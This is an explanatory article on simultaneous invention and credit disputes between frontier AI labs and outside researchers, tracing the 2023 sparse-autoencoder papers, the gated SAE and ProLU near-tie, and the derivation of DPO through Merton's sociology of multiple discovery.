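# Who was first? Simultaneous invention and disputed credit between AI labs and outside researchers in alignment

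## What it means to be first, and who the two sides are

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Much of it happens at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Universities, nonprofits and people working alone also do much of it. Researchers inside and outside the labs read the same papers, and many work on the same problems. Several times, a lab and an outside group have published much the same method within weeks or months of each other. Arguments about priority, the claim to have been first, tend to follow.

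In autumn 2023, two groups published nearly the same method for picking apart what happens inside a language model. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) appeared in September, and none of the researchers listed a frontier lab as an affiliation. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) came from Anthropic in October. Both groups trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that re-describes a model's activations (the numbers the model computes internally while it processes text) as sums of a few items from a large learned set. The outside group published first by a few weeks, but projects like these probably take months, so the order of publication is weak evidence about who thought of the method first or who first had it working.

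### Five things "first" can mean

Suppose the new idea is to detect when a chatbot is making up an answer by asking it the same question ten times in different words and distrusting the answer if the replies disagree. At least five people could claim to have been first.

1. Having the idea. A student thinks of the trick on a bus in January and tells nobody. She has only her memory to show for it.
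2. Writing it down privately. In February an engineer at a lab describes the trick in a memo on the company's internal server. The file carries a date, but outsiders can check it only if the company lets them.
3. Making it public. In April a hobbyist posts three paragraphs about the trick on a forum. He hasn't tried it. Still, anyone can now read it and build on it.
4. Showing convincingly that it works. In June a university group tests the trick on ten models against the best rival methods and releases the results with the code. How much testing is enough depends on the reader, so this kind of "first" has no sharp date.
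5. Making others adopt it. In September another lab builds the trick into a free tool. By the new year most developers use it, and most of them think the lab invented it.

All five are telling the truth. They could agree on every date and still argue about who was first, because each means something different by the word. Real disputes are often like this, with one party pointing to a memo and the other to a public post. The dates also don't show who learned from whom. The engineer may have overheard the student talking about the idea, or may never have heard of her.

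A community decides who gets credit, and it may weigh the five claims however it likes. An INSEAD Knowledge article on simultaneous discoveries describes credit as a social construct and cites Susan Cozzens's book about a dispute over credit for a medical discovery.

### Multiple discovery

Sociologists use the term "multiple discovery" when the same finding turns up in two or more places. The standard example is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both developed, and a more recent one is the jet engine, which Hans von Ohain and Frank Whittle both invented. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of some 150 cases under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* Storer, in *Introduction*, which opens a collection of papers on the sociology of science, names their work among those that established the basic ideas about how science and technology evolve socially.

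Robert Merton was the sociologist who did the most work on simultaneous discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he defined "multiples" as similar discoveries by scientists who worked independently, whether at about the same time or years apart. He argued that once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned to the same problem, somebody will very likely find the answer, and quite possibly several people will. He noted that the theory fits its own history, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein had all arrived at some version of it.

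Merton had gone further in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke's summary in the *London Review of Books*, Merton argued that independent simultaneous discovery is the rule and that singletons, discoveries only one person makes, need explaining. He explained them as multiples cut short, in which one researcher publishes, the others drop the problem or never finish, and the record shows a single discoverer. He found support for this in how much scientists worry about priority, because they evidently believe that someone else is close behind.

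This is clever but very hard to test, because if a lone discovery counts as a multiple that never got to happen, no lone discovery can count against the theory. The measured rates don't settle the question either. Clancy reviewed the attempts to measure them in *How common is independent discovery?* and concluded that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas already known to be important and much less common for the rest. The blog (Roughly) Daily (2025) gives his tentative figures as around 2–3% for simultaneous scientific discoveries, and perhaps an 8% chance that someone will reinvent a given invention within the next decade. Rates that low are consistent both with Merton's view that publication stops the runners-up and with most ideas having only one finder to begin with. Merton himself pointed out part of the difficulty, which is that historians know who solved a problem but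 usually don't know how many others tried and failed.

Clancy's split between big ideas and the rest is probably the more useful result for alignment. The methods people dispute credit for are the prominent ones, which are also the most likely to have a second discoverer.

Merton's definition of multiples refers to "similar" discoveries, so the number of multiples also depends on how similar two discoveries must be to count. The jet engine is listed as one multiple, for example, but von Ohain and Whittle built engines of different design. In *Multiple Discoveries and the Central Message* (1983), the economist Don Patinkin argued that a scientist has made a discovery only if it belongs to the central message of the work, which excludes a passing remark that later turns out to contain the idea. Under a standard this strict, many famous multiples are reduced to one discoverer and some near misses,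 while under a loose one almost anything has a precursor. Alignment researchers can compare discoveries more easily than most historians can, because their methods usually come with equations that a reader can lay side by side, but someone still has to decide which differences matter.

### Why scientists fight over it

Merton had examined priority disputes in 1957, in *Priorities in Scientific Discovery*. Scientists give up ownership of a finding when they publish it and receive recognition in return. Because science recognizes originality, a scientist who honestly reaches the same result second receives much less. On this account, priority disputes result from how science rewards people, and even scientists of good character will have them.

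The same institution also has a norm of modesty, which makes priority an embarrassing subject. In the 1963 paper Merton offered a rule of thumb that when a biographer says his subject cared nothing for priority, readers can expect to find that person in a priority fight not many pages later. One of his examples is the surgeon William Halsted, whom Harvey Cushing called indifferent to priority. About twenty pages later, the same book includes a letter in which Halsted says he anticipated all of a rival's work on cocaine as an anaesthetic by five or six years. He also complains that a Viennese colleague whom he had taught to use the drug wrote it up without mentioning him.

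Merton traced two habits to this reward system, and both affect the evidence for who was first. One is keeping early work secret for fear of being beaten by a competitor, which leaves real discoveries that outsiders can't date. The other is publishing too soon to claim credit, which produces public dates with little work behind them, as with the hobbyist's three untested paragraphs. Merton quotes followers of Saint-Simon who were already complaining in the 1820s that the man of science, haunted by a possible competitor, had to work in haste and isolation.

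### Labs, academics and independents

A good deal of outside alignment research comes from people who neither work nor study at a university, so the common description of these disputes as "labs against academics" is too narrow. "Lab" is clear enough if it means a frontier lab, but "academics" leaves out independent researchers, who have no employer for the work and often live on grants, as well as people in nonprofits or training programmes for newcomers.

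The September 2023 paper has five authors and lists four affiliations, none of them a university: EleutherAI, a nonprofit that grew out of an online group of volunteers; MATS, a programme that pairs new alignment researchers with mentors; the Bristol AI Safety Centre; and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception in AI models. One author, Robert Huben, lists no affiliation, and the contact addresses are Gmail accounts. The Anthropic paper, by contrast, has twenty-four authors and one affiliation.

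People also change sides. Hoagy Cunningham, the outside paper's first author, had by May 2024 co-written Anthropic's follow-up, *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Some people work on both sides at once. In 2024 Neel Nanda, who led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, co-wrote one sparse-autoencoder paper with his colleagues there and another with Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask, who worked outside it. So it can be odd to say that a lab had an idea first if the person who had it was working elsewhere that year.

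### Where the work appears

Machine learning researchers publish more at conferences than in journals. Conference peer review takes months, so most researchers first release a preprint, a version made public before review. They usually post it on arXiv, a server that independently records each paper's submission date but does not vouch for its contents.

Alignment researchers also share work on forums, mainly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are faster and less formal than papers. They post half-finished results there and argue about them in the comments. In practice, these posts count as scholarship. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026), for example, cites a 2022 Alignment Forum post by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge alongside conference papers and preprints. But nobody has to cite a forum post, and a researcher who doesn't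 read the forums may never learn that a post exists.

Labs use all of these and also publish on their own websites. Bricken and colleagues published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, a site for Anthropic's interpretability work. The paper is dated 4 October 2023, and the announcement on the company's main page, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), is dated 5 October. A copy of *Towards Monosemanticity* also appeared on a forum. A company can publish on its own site without a referee's approval, and it sets the date itself. This hardly matters for a paper that people start discussing the same day, because they would notice a false date at once, but it could matter for a page that few people saw.

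The publication channel also affects what later readers think happened. *Improving Robustness* lists the outside paper as an arXiv preprint with Cunningham's name first. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) lists it as an International Conference on Learning Representations paper, with Huben's name first and the date October 2023. The Anthropic paper came out that same month, so someone who read only the second list would see a tie. Someone who read both lists might take "Huben" and "Cunningham" for two different papers.

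### What credit is worth, and whether it should matter

For an outside researcher, one well-known result can be most of the case for the next grant or job, quite possibly a job at a lab. If another group publishes first (researchers call this being scooped), the researcher can lose much of that case, and an independent researcher has no salary to fall back on. A lab can withstand losing a race, but it gains from winning. Winning helps it compete with other labs for recruits who want to work where the ideas come from, and gives it influence over research agendas. If the field adopts a lab's version of a method, with its vocabulary and list of open problems, many people the lab doesn't pay will be working on questions it chose. Both 2023 papers made adoption easier, the outside group by releasing its code and Anthropic by adding an appendix of advice on training sparse autoencoders.

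Some people think it doesn't matter who was first, because a duplicated result is useful either way. Merton himself made a large part of this argument, against funding bodies that wanted to cut "wasteful duplication". Two independent discoveries help to confirm each other, although he admitted that scientists have sometimes arrived independently at the same error. A second announcement also makes it more likely that people will notice the result, since many findings have been published and then forgotten until someone rediscovered them.

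Merton's other argument is that duplicate efforts insure against failure. Nobody knows beforehand how many groups a problem will need, so a funder who backs only one to save money may end up with no discovery. If three groups make the discovery, it seems inevitable and two of them seem unnecessary, but only in hindsight. Merton granted that duplication can be a waste on routine problems and that past some point one more team adds very little, though he could not say where that point lies.

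This is a good argument against treating the runner-up as a failure. The history still matters, even to readers who don't care who gets the credit, because agreement between the two groups is stronger confirmation if the second hadn't seen the first group's results.

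## Sparse feature dictionaries: what the dated documents show

The two groups that published in autumn 2023 left many dated papers, forum posts and lab notes, which readers can use to reconstruct part of what each group had seen of the other's work. The two papers have elements in common, down to the equations.

### Superposition and the sparse autoencoder

Most neurons in a language model don't stand for just one thing, which makes the model harder to understand. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network represents more properties of its input ("features") than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions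 at right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. The small overlaps cause little interference as long as few features are active at once.

If the hypothesis holds, every activation vector is a sum of a few feature directions in different amounts. *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, a forum post from June 2023, gives the example of a model that outputs "prince" because its activations contain 2 units of a royal feature, 0.5 of a male one and 3 of a young one. The researcher sees only the total and must work out both the directions and the amounts. This problem is called dictionary learning, and solving it exactly is very slow.

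A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a cheap approximation with two parts. The encoder takes the activation vector $x$ and computes an amount for each feature:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e)$$

Each row of the matrix $W_e$ looks for one feature and $b_e$ sets the thresholds. ReLU turns negative results into zero, so a feature is either off or present in some positive amount. The decoder then rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the feature directions, which are the columns of $W_d$:

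$$\hat{x} = W_d f$$

Training adjusts the matrices to make this loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f \rVert_1$$

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is the L1 penalty, which adds up the amounts in $f$ and weights the sum by $\lambda$. Without a penalty, the autoencoder could use hundreds of features for every input, which would make the model no easier to understand.

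Suppose the activation is (1, 1) and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and the diagonal (0.71, 0.71). One unit each of (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds the activation exactly, with an L1 penalty of 2. About 1.41 units of the diagonal alone also rebuild it exactly, with a penalty of about 1.41, so training favors the single feature. The directions must all have length one. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the amounts, without making the autoencoder any sparser.

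The same example shows how an SAE can go wrong. If the model stored two separate features at (1, 0) and (0, 1) that often occurred together, training would still push the SAE towards learning the diagonal as a single feature.

### Dictionary learning before 2023

Very little of this was new. Bruno Olshausen and David Field worked on sparse coding in the 1990s as a theory of the visual cortex. Other researchers later tried it on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent single words. Bricken and colleagues credit teams led by Faruqui and Arora with using sparse coding to find linear structure in these embeddings, and a team led by Zhang with using dictionary learning on a similar problem. A team led by Subramanian used a sparse autoencoder on word embeddings before alignment researchers took up the method.

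In 2021 Zeyu Yun, Yubei Chen, Olshausen and Yann LeCun applied dictionary learning to a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. Their transformer had 12 layers, and they looked for fewer features than it had dimensions. Their work therefore did not address superposition, in which a network has more features than dimensions.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (September 2022), by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, made superposition a central problem. The paper showed that small networks develop superposition in training when the useful features are sparse, and it listed three ways to deal with it. Researchers could build models without superposition, use dictionary learning to extract the features from models that have it, or combine the two. Anthropic therefore has a dated public claim to having proposed dictionary learning as one of three possible remedies for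 superposition.

In mid-December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was a small AI safety company in London, so this report counts the three as outside researchers, although they were employees and kept their code proprietary. They named Anthropic's recent results as their motivation.

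They made artificial data by choosing random feature directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and adding up a few at a time. Because they had chosen the features, they could check whether an autoencoder found them. For each true direction they took the closest learned direction, measured the cosine of the angle between the two (1 if they coincide, 0 if they are at right angles), and averaged the results. A plain SAE recovered the true features almost completely when the L1 penalty was within a range spanning nearly a factor of ten, even with dictionaries several times too large. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought the autoencoder might rebuild the data well from the wrong directions.

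The method did badly on the activations of a real six-layer language model. Dictionaries of different sizes learned different features, which shouldn't happen if they had found the true ones. In a later comment on the post, Sharkey said he strongly suspected that the autoencoders were undertrained. The three also worried that the method might take more compute than training the model itself, and wrote that building models without superposition looked increasingly attractive.

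Anthropic tried that other route and gave it up. Brian Chen trained models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain this using a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common features, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the model predicts that feature's word perfectly, but otherwise has to choose among three equally likely words, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires for two features, the model always has to choose between two equally likely words, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.7. Because the second loss is lower, training favours a neuron that mixes two features, even without superposition.

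Each group was hopeful for a time about the approach that the other would give up or had doubts about. The December report has a strong claim to credit for showing that a simple SAE can recover features in superposition on artificial data, but only a weak claim for showing that SAEs work on language models.

### What each side made public in 2023

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge did more work in January and February and posted it as slides on 30 April in *Minor sparse coding update*. They shrank the language model from 256 dimensions to 16 and listed a random sample of the features the autoencoder had found. Some were easy to name, such as Greek letters or the full stop after "Mr" and "Dr". The team marked several others as responding to a mixture of things.

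The next month, Anthropic's interpretability team said in *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a set of informal notes, that it was now concentrating on dictionary learning and building the infrastructure for a large-scale study. It hadn't settled on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team worried that an older dictionary-learning algorithm might be too powerful, because it could find features the model has no means of reading. This was a reason to prefer the setup Sharkey's team had used, but the Anthropic researchers found SAEs more fragile and more sensitive to their settings. In the experiment they reported, they used an older algorithm on artificial data and scored it with the cosine measure from the Conjecture report.

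Meanwhile, the people who would write the September paper were posting on the forums every few weeks. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, dated 2 June, reproduced the December results on artificial data and released code for them. A replication on small transformers followed on 16 June. A 5 July post tentatively claimed more than 600 features with a single meaning in a small language model. A 17 July post reported that sparse coding beat the alternatives on an automated test of interpretability, a finding that became the main result of the September paper.

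The outside group announced its main finding in these forum posts eleven weeks before Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*. If only finished papers count, its lead was a few weeks. Anthropic's next set of notes, *Circuits Updates — July 2023*, covered memorization, attention heads and a list of features that would matter for safety, but did not report on the dictionary-learning project's progress.

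### The two papers side by side

Robert Huben, one of the outside authors, published *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* on 7 October 2023, three days after the Anthropic paper came out. It lists the similarities and differences part by part. Both groups used the loss given above, a single hidden layer and ReLU. The table gives the main differences, some from Huben's list and some from the papers.

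| | Outside group, September 2023 | Anthropic, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, public models with 6 and 24 layers | A custom model with one layer |
| Activations | Mainly the residual stream | The MLP layer |
| Weights | Tied | Untied |
| Bias terms | Encoder only | Encoder and decoder |
| SAE training data | 5–50 million activation vectors | 8 billion activation vectors |
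| Features per dimension | 0.5 to 8 | 1 to 256 |
| Features that stop firing | Left alone | Restarted during training |

The residual stream is the running total that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. An MLP layer is a block of neurons that does some of the processing in between. In an SAE with tied weights, the encoder and decoder share one matrix, so the direction that detects a feature is also the direction that rebuilds it. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

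$$c = \mathrm{ReLU}(Mx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = M^{T}c$$

where $M^{T}$ is $M$ with its rows and columns exchanged. Bricken and colleagues use two separate matrices, and they subtract a learned offset $b_d$ from the input and add it back at the end:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

The December 2022 design had a bias only on the encoder, like the outside group's version, and a separate decoder matrix, like Anthropic's. Each group changed one thing about this design, and neither change alters the basic method.

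Even the difference over tied weights may reflect which part of the model each group studied rather than different ideas about SAEs. Cunningham and colleagues found that tying the weights did no harm on the residual stream but somewhat reduced performance on MLP activations, where separate matrices kept more features alive. Anthropic worked on an MLP layer. Neel Nanda, one of the external researchers Anthropic invited to comment on its paper, trained his own SAE on an MLP layer. He found that a feature's encoder and decoder directions typically had a cosine similarity of only 0.5, and concluded that the weights should not be tied.

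The amounts of training data differ far more, by a factor of at least 160. A single training run took the outside group under an hour on one graphics processor. The outside group studied larger language models, though. Huben estimates that Anthropic's model had about 200,000 parameters, excluding those that handle its vocabulary, compared with 19 million in the smaller Pythia model. Anthropic used its greater computing power to train the autoencoder thoroughly, and chose the simplest language model it could.

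Both teams tested interpretability with a procedure that OpenAI researchers had published earlier that year. One language model reads passages where a feature is active and describes the feature. A model then uses the description to predict how active the feature will be on other text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features for each method and found SAE features far more interpretable than single dimensions, random directions or the output of two standard statistical methods. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last. Individual scores were uneven, with the first five features in one layer scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

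Anthropic found the same advantage over neurons in an automated test using its own model, Claude. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, also rated a small sample of 162 features and neurons by hand, without knowing which was which, on a scale that went up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning he couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In another automated test, Claude used descriptions of the features and neurons to judge which words each one made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

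A feature that a human can describe might still have no effect on what the model does, so both teams also intervened on features. The outside group used sentences that require identifying which of two people receives something. By changing SAE features, the group could switch the model's answer to a different name with fewer edits than a standard statistical method needed. Anthropic's best-known case is a feature for Arabic script. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the text on which the feature fired. Switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting Arabic, and holding it on made the model write Arabic. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a feature whose activity had a 0.91 correlation with this one's.

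Neither group's dictionaries reconstructed the activations perfectly. When the outside group replaced one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity (roughly, the number of equally likely options for the next word) rose from 25 to 40. Anthropic's reconstruction kept 79% of the MLP layer's contribution to prediction, and its largest dictionary kept 94.5%. These figures can't be compared directly, because perplexity measures the whole model's performance and Anthropic's percentages measure how much of a single layer's contribution was kept.

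Anthropic probably has the better claim to a convincing demonstration, because it trained for much longer and checked individual features from more angles. But it used a one-layer model, and Bricken and colleagues cite the outside work on deeper models as a reason to think their result would generalize.

### How independent they were

The acknowledgements are more useful here than the dates, because they show that people on each side had read the other side's drafts by the time the papers came out. Cunningham and colleagues say they were building on Sharkey's December report. Sharkey was also their co-author and by his own account supervised the project. They thank Jermyn, of Anthropic, for feedback on earlier versions, OpenAI's interpretability team for discussions, and OpenAI for free use of its models. The Anthropic paper thanks four of the five outside authors for detailed comments: Cunningham,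 Logan Smith (listed as Logan Riggs on the September paper), Huben and Aidan Ewart.

The December report's influence on Anthropic is nearly as well documented. In the May notes, Anthropic thanks Sharkey's team for comments. In the October paper, Bricken and colleagues write that Sharkey and his co-authors "deserve credit" for focusing on dictionary learning and especially on sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic had been exploring as one approach among several. They describe the series of posts that ended in the September paper as a parallel investigation motivated by *Toy Models*. Huben says both teams followed the December report's lead, but that he doesn't know how directly it inspired Anthropic.

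The author contributions in the Anthropic paper credit Trenton Bricken with first implementing sparse autoencoders there and arguing for them. The Conjecture report thanks a Trenton Bricken, without naming an employer, for comments before publication. According to *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, Bricken, "at Anthropic", had replicated the report's results by the start of June 2023. So the person who brought the method into Anthropic's project had read the outside work early and reproduced it.

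Bricken may not have got the idea from Conjecture, since he was working on a closely related one before its December report existed. An appendix to the report cites a 2022 paper by Bricken and co-authors, which found that autoencoders trained to remove noise learn sparse features. Sharkey's team tried that approach and confirmed that it also recovered the true features, but decided against it because the noise level needed careful tuning. The influence may have run in both directions.

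Merton's definition of multiple discovery requires the discoverers to have worked independently. The two papers are a poor example of it, though one reader commented under Huben's comparison that they showed the field was in a period of multiple discovery. Both papers' choice of method traces back to the December report, and through it to *Toy Models*. The two groups ran their experiments separately, with different code, models and layers. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that SAEs produce interpretable features in more than one setting, but it barely supports the idea that the two groups would have arrived at SAEs without each other.

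The groups didn't stay separate either. By 2024 Cunningham was at Anthropic and coauthored *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024), which applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Its dictionaries had up to 34 million features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic soon used in a public demonstration. Fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

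Anthropic had also moved from the MLP layer to the residual stream, where the outside group had worked. Templeton and colleagues give technical reasons, chiefly that the residual stream is smaller and so takes less compute to work with. Those reasons may fully explain the move. With Cunningham on the team, it would be hard to say whether the choice came from Anthropic or the outside group, and by then the two were mostly no longer separate sides.

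### Gated SAEs and ProLU

The L1 penalty has a flaw that led to another near-tie. It penalizes the strength of each active feature as well as its use, so the autoencoder minimizes its loss by reporting every active feature as weaker than it is. A reader gave a simple example in the comments on the Conjecture report. If the task is to reconstruct the number 2, and the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess, the best guess is 1.5. Sharkey had raised the problem in the same thread and said that he and collaborators were working on it.

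Two repairs, Google DeepMind's gated SAE and Glen Taggart's ProLU, appeared within days of each other in late April 2024. The gated SAE calculates which features are on separately from how strong they are, and applies the penalty only to the first calculation. The two calculations share some of their weights, which limits the added computation. ProLU, which Taggart posted on the forums, changes the encoder's ReLU. If the signal for a feature is 2 and the encoder's bias is −0.5, ReLU adds them and outputs 1.5. ProLU uses the sum only to check that the feature should be on, then outputs 2.

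Both methods separate detecting whether a feature is present from estimating how strong it is, but they use different mathematics. They were published only a few days apart, too close together for either side to have built its method from the other's publication. This looks much more like a real multiple than the 2023 papers do. It is also what we would expect from Merton's account, because the flaw was public knowledge, SAEs took little compute to train, and many people were already looking for a fix. The dates can't rule out private conversations, which are common in a field this small.

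### What the credit is for

Later work has made it less clear what the 2023 papers showed. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and for transformers with random weights. If this is right, a high score is weak evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned, because a random transformer has learned nothing.

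Bricken and colleagues had tried a control of this kind by shuffling the weights of their trained model. They found many features that responded to a single token, and others they couldn't interpret, which fired on seemingly arbitrary text. They concluded that training had produced a richer structure. But they judged this by inspecting the features, while the 2025 result concerns the automated measures that most later work relies on. The interventions are stronger evidence than the scores, since switching off the Arabic feature changed what the trained model predicted.

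This weakens some claims to be first more than others. Sharkey's team still has its result on artificial data, where the true features were known, and both 2023 groups still have the credit for getting much of the field to use SAEs. But the 2023 groups' claim to have shown that SAEs reveal what a language model has learned is weaker than it seemed at the time, so it matters less which group published it first.

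### What dates can settle

One reviewer of the Conjecture report mistook it, or the September paper, for a reproduction of Anthropic's results. This was an easy mistake to make, since the Anthropic paper was much better known. Someone replied that a reproduction was impossible given the timing. The reviewer checked the dates, apologized and said the earlier work now looked more impressive.

A publication date also proves that the work existed by then, but not when it began. The slides from Sharkey and colleagues are unusual in recording when the team did the work. They were posted at least two months later, even though the ten slides needed no peer review. That delay is longer than the gap between the September and October papers, and an outsider can't tell which group had a working SAE first from what the groups didn't publish. Anthropic's July notes don't mention dictionary learning, but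 this doesn't suggest that the team had dropped it, since it published a very large study less than three months later.

The original documents are also worth checking because even careful authors misdescribe each other's work. Bricken and colleagues, who were generous with credit, say that Sharkey's team studied a one-layer transformer, whereas the December report describes six layers. The error is harmless here, but it makes the earlier work look closer to Anthropic's own one-layer study than it was.

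Influence is the hardest thing to put a date on. Acknowledgements record the contacts that authors chose to mention, and no public document shows what Bricken said about the December draft or what he learned from it. Sharkey thinks the report probably sped up this line of research by 0.1 to 4 months. He has a reason to give a large figure, so this modest one is more believable, but no one can check it against the record, because it depends on what Anthropic would have done without the report.

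## Preference optimization: what comparing the mathematics shows

In May 2023 two groups, one at Google and the other at Stanford, published ways of training a language model directly on people's preferences, without reinforcement learning. Google DeepMind followed with a third method in October. These groups left much less of a written record than the sparse-autoencoder researchers did. The Google group's paper has no acknowledgements, and the Stanford paper thanks only its funders and providers of computing power. But each method can be written as a formula of a line or two, so readers can compare the methods directly.

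All three methods start from people's choices of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The standard way to use these choices was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model to score answers so that the scores match people's choices as closely as possible. They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with an algorithm called PPO. This works, but it is complex to run. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), the Google paper, describes a PPO setup that often holds four models of the same size in memory at once.

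### Deriving DPO

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the goal of RLHF and looked for a shorter way to reach it. For any given prompt, write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ for the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and $r(y)$ for the reward. The goal is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0\right)$$

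The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_0)$ over the model's own answers, and it measures how far the model has moved from the frozen copy. The objective penalizes this movement because a reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For a given reward, this problem has an exact solution. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns it into a minimization:

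$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]$$

The bracket is the logarithm of $\pi$ divided by $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$. That denominator doesn't add up to one over all answers, so it isn't a probability distribution yet. Dividing it by its total, $Z$, makes it one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

The quantity to minimize is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z$. $Z$ does not depend on the model, and the KL term is at least zero, with equality only when the two distributions are identical. So the best model is $\pi^*$.

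Suppose the frozen model gives two answers with probability 50% each, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the formula multiplies the better answer's probability by about 2.72, and after rescaling the probabilities are 73% and 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is about 22,000, and the worse answer's probability falls to nearly zero.

The formula is hard to use in practice, because $Z$ is a sum over every answer the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around and solved for the reward:

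$$r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \beta\log Z$$

Apart from the $Z$ term, an answer's reward is how much more likely the optimal model makes it than the frozen model did, on a log scale. The troublesome $Z$ remains, but it depends only on the prompt.

RLHF already relied on a model of human choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ as

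$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sigma\left(r(y_w) - r(y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the rewards are equal the probability is 50%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Only the difference matters. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z$, and subtracting one from the other removes it. Putting the model under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and making the recorded choices as probable as possible gives the DPO loss:

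$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\beta\rho), \qquad \rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}$$

Computing the log-ratio gap $\rho$ takes four log-probabilities per pair, with no reward model and no new text from the language model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the rewriting loses nothing important, because it can represent every reward that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt.

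Most of these steps were old, and Rafailov and colleagues attribute them to earlier work. They trace the KL-penalized goal to papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues from 2017 and 2020. They cite four works for the exact solution, including a 2007 paper on robot control by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal, the oldest of the four, and a 2022 paper on fine-tuning language models by Tomasz Korbak and colleagues. They also cite the 2022 paper for the difficulty of estimating $Z$. Solving for the reward takes a line of algebra. The new step was to put the result into the Bradley-Terry model, where $Z$, the term that had made the exact solution hard to use, cancels out.

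That step is short, and everything it needed was in print by 2022. This could mean that somebody else would soon have found it, as Merton's theory predicts, or that it was less obvious than it looks in hindsight. The list of author contributions gives some idea of how the Stanford group found it. Archit Sharma started a discussion about using weighted regression instead of PPO, the line of work that includes the 2007 paper. Rafael Rafailov, in discussions with Eric Mitchell, proposed treating language models as reward models. Rafailov also derived the loss, and Mitchell wrote the first implementation.

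Later accounts don't always distinguish DPO's new steps from older ones. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the closed-form solution linking reward to the optimal policy as the key idea of DPO, although Rafailov and colleagues credit that step to others.

*Direct Preference Optimization* tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. On film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, 22 training runs showed DPO earning more reward than PPO for the same distance from the frozen model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summary above a human-written one about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO at its best setting. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue results are weaker evidence about PPO, because the researchers couldn't get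 a publicly available PPO model to do better than its untuned base model. They used the best of 128 sampled answers as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO did about as well or better.

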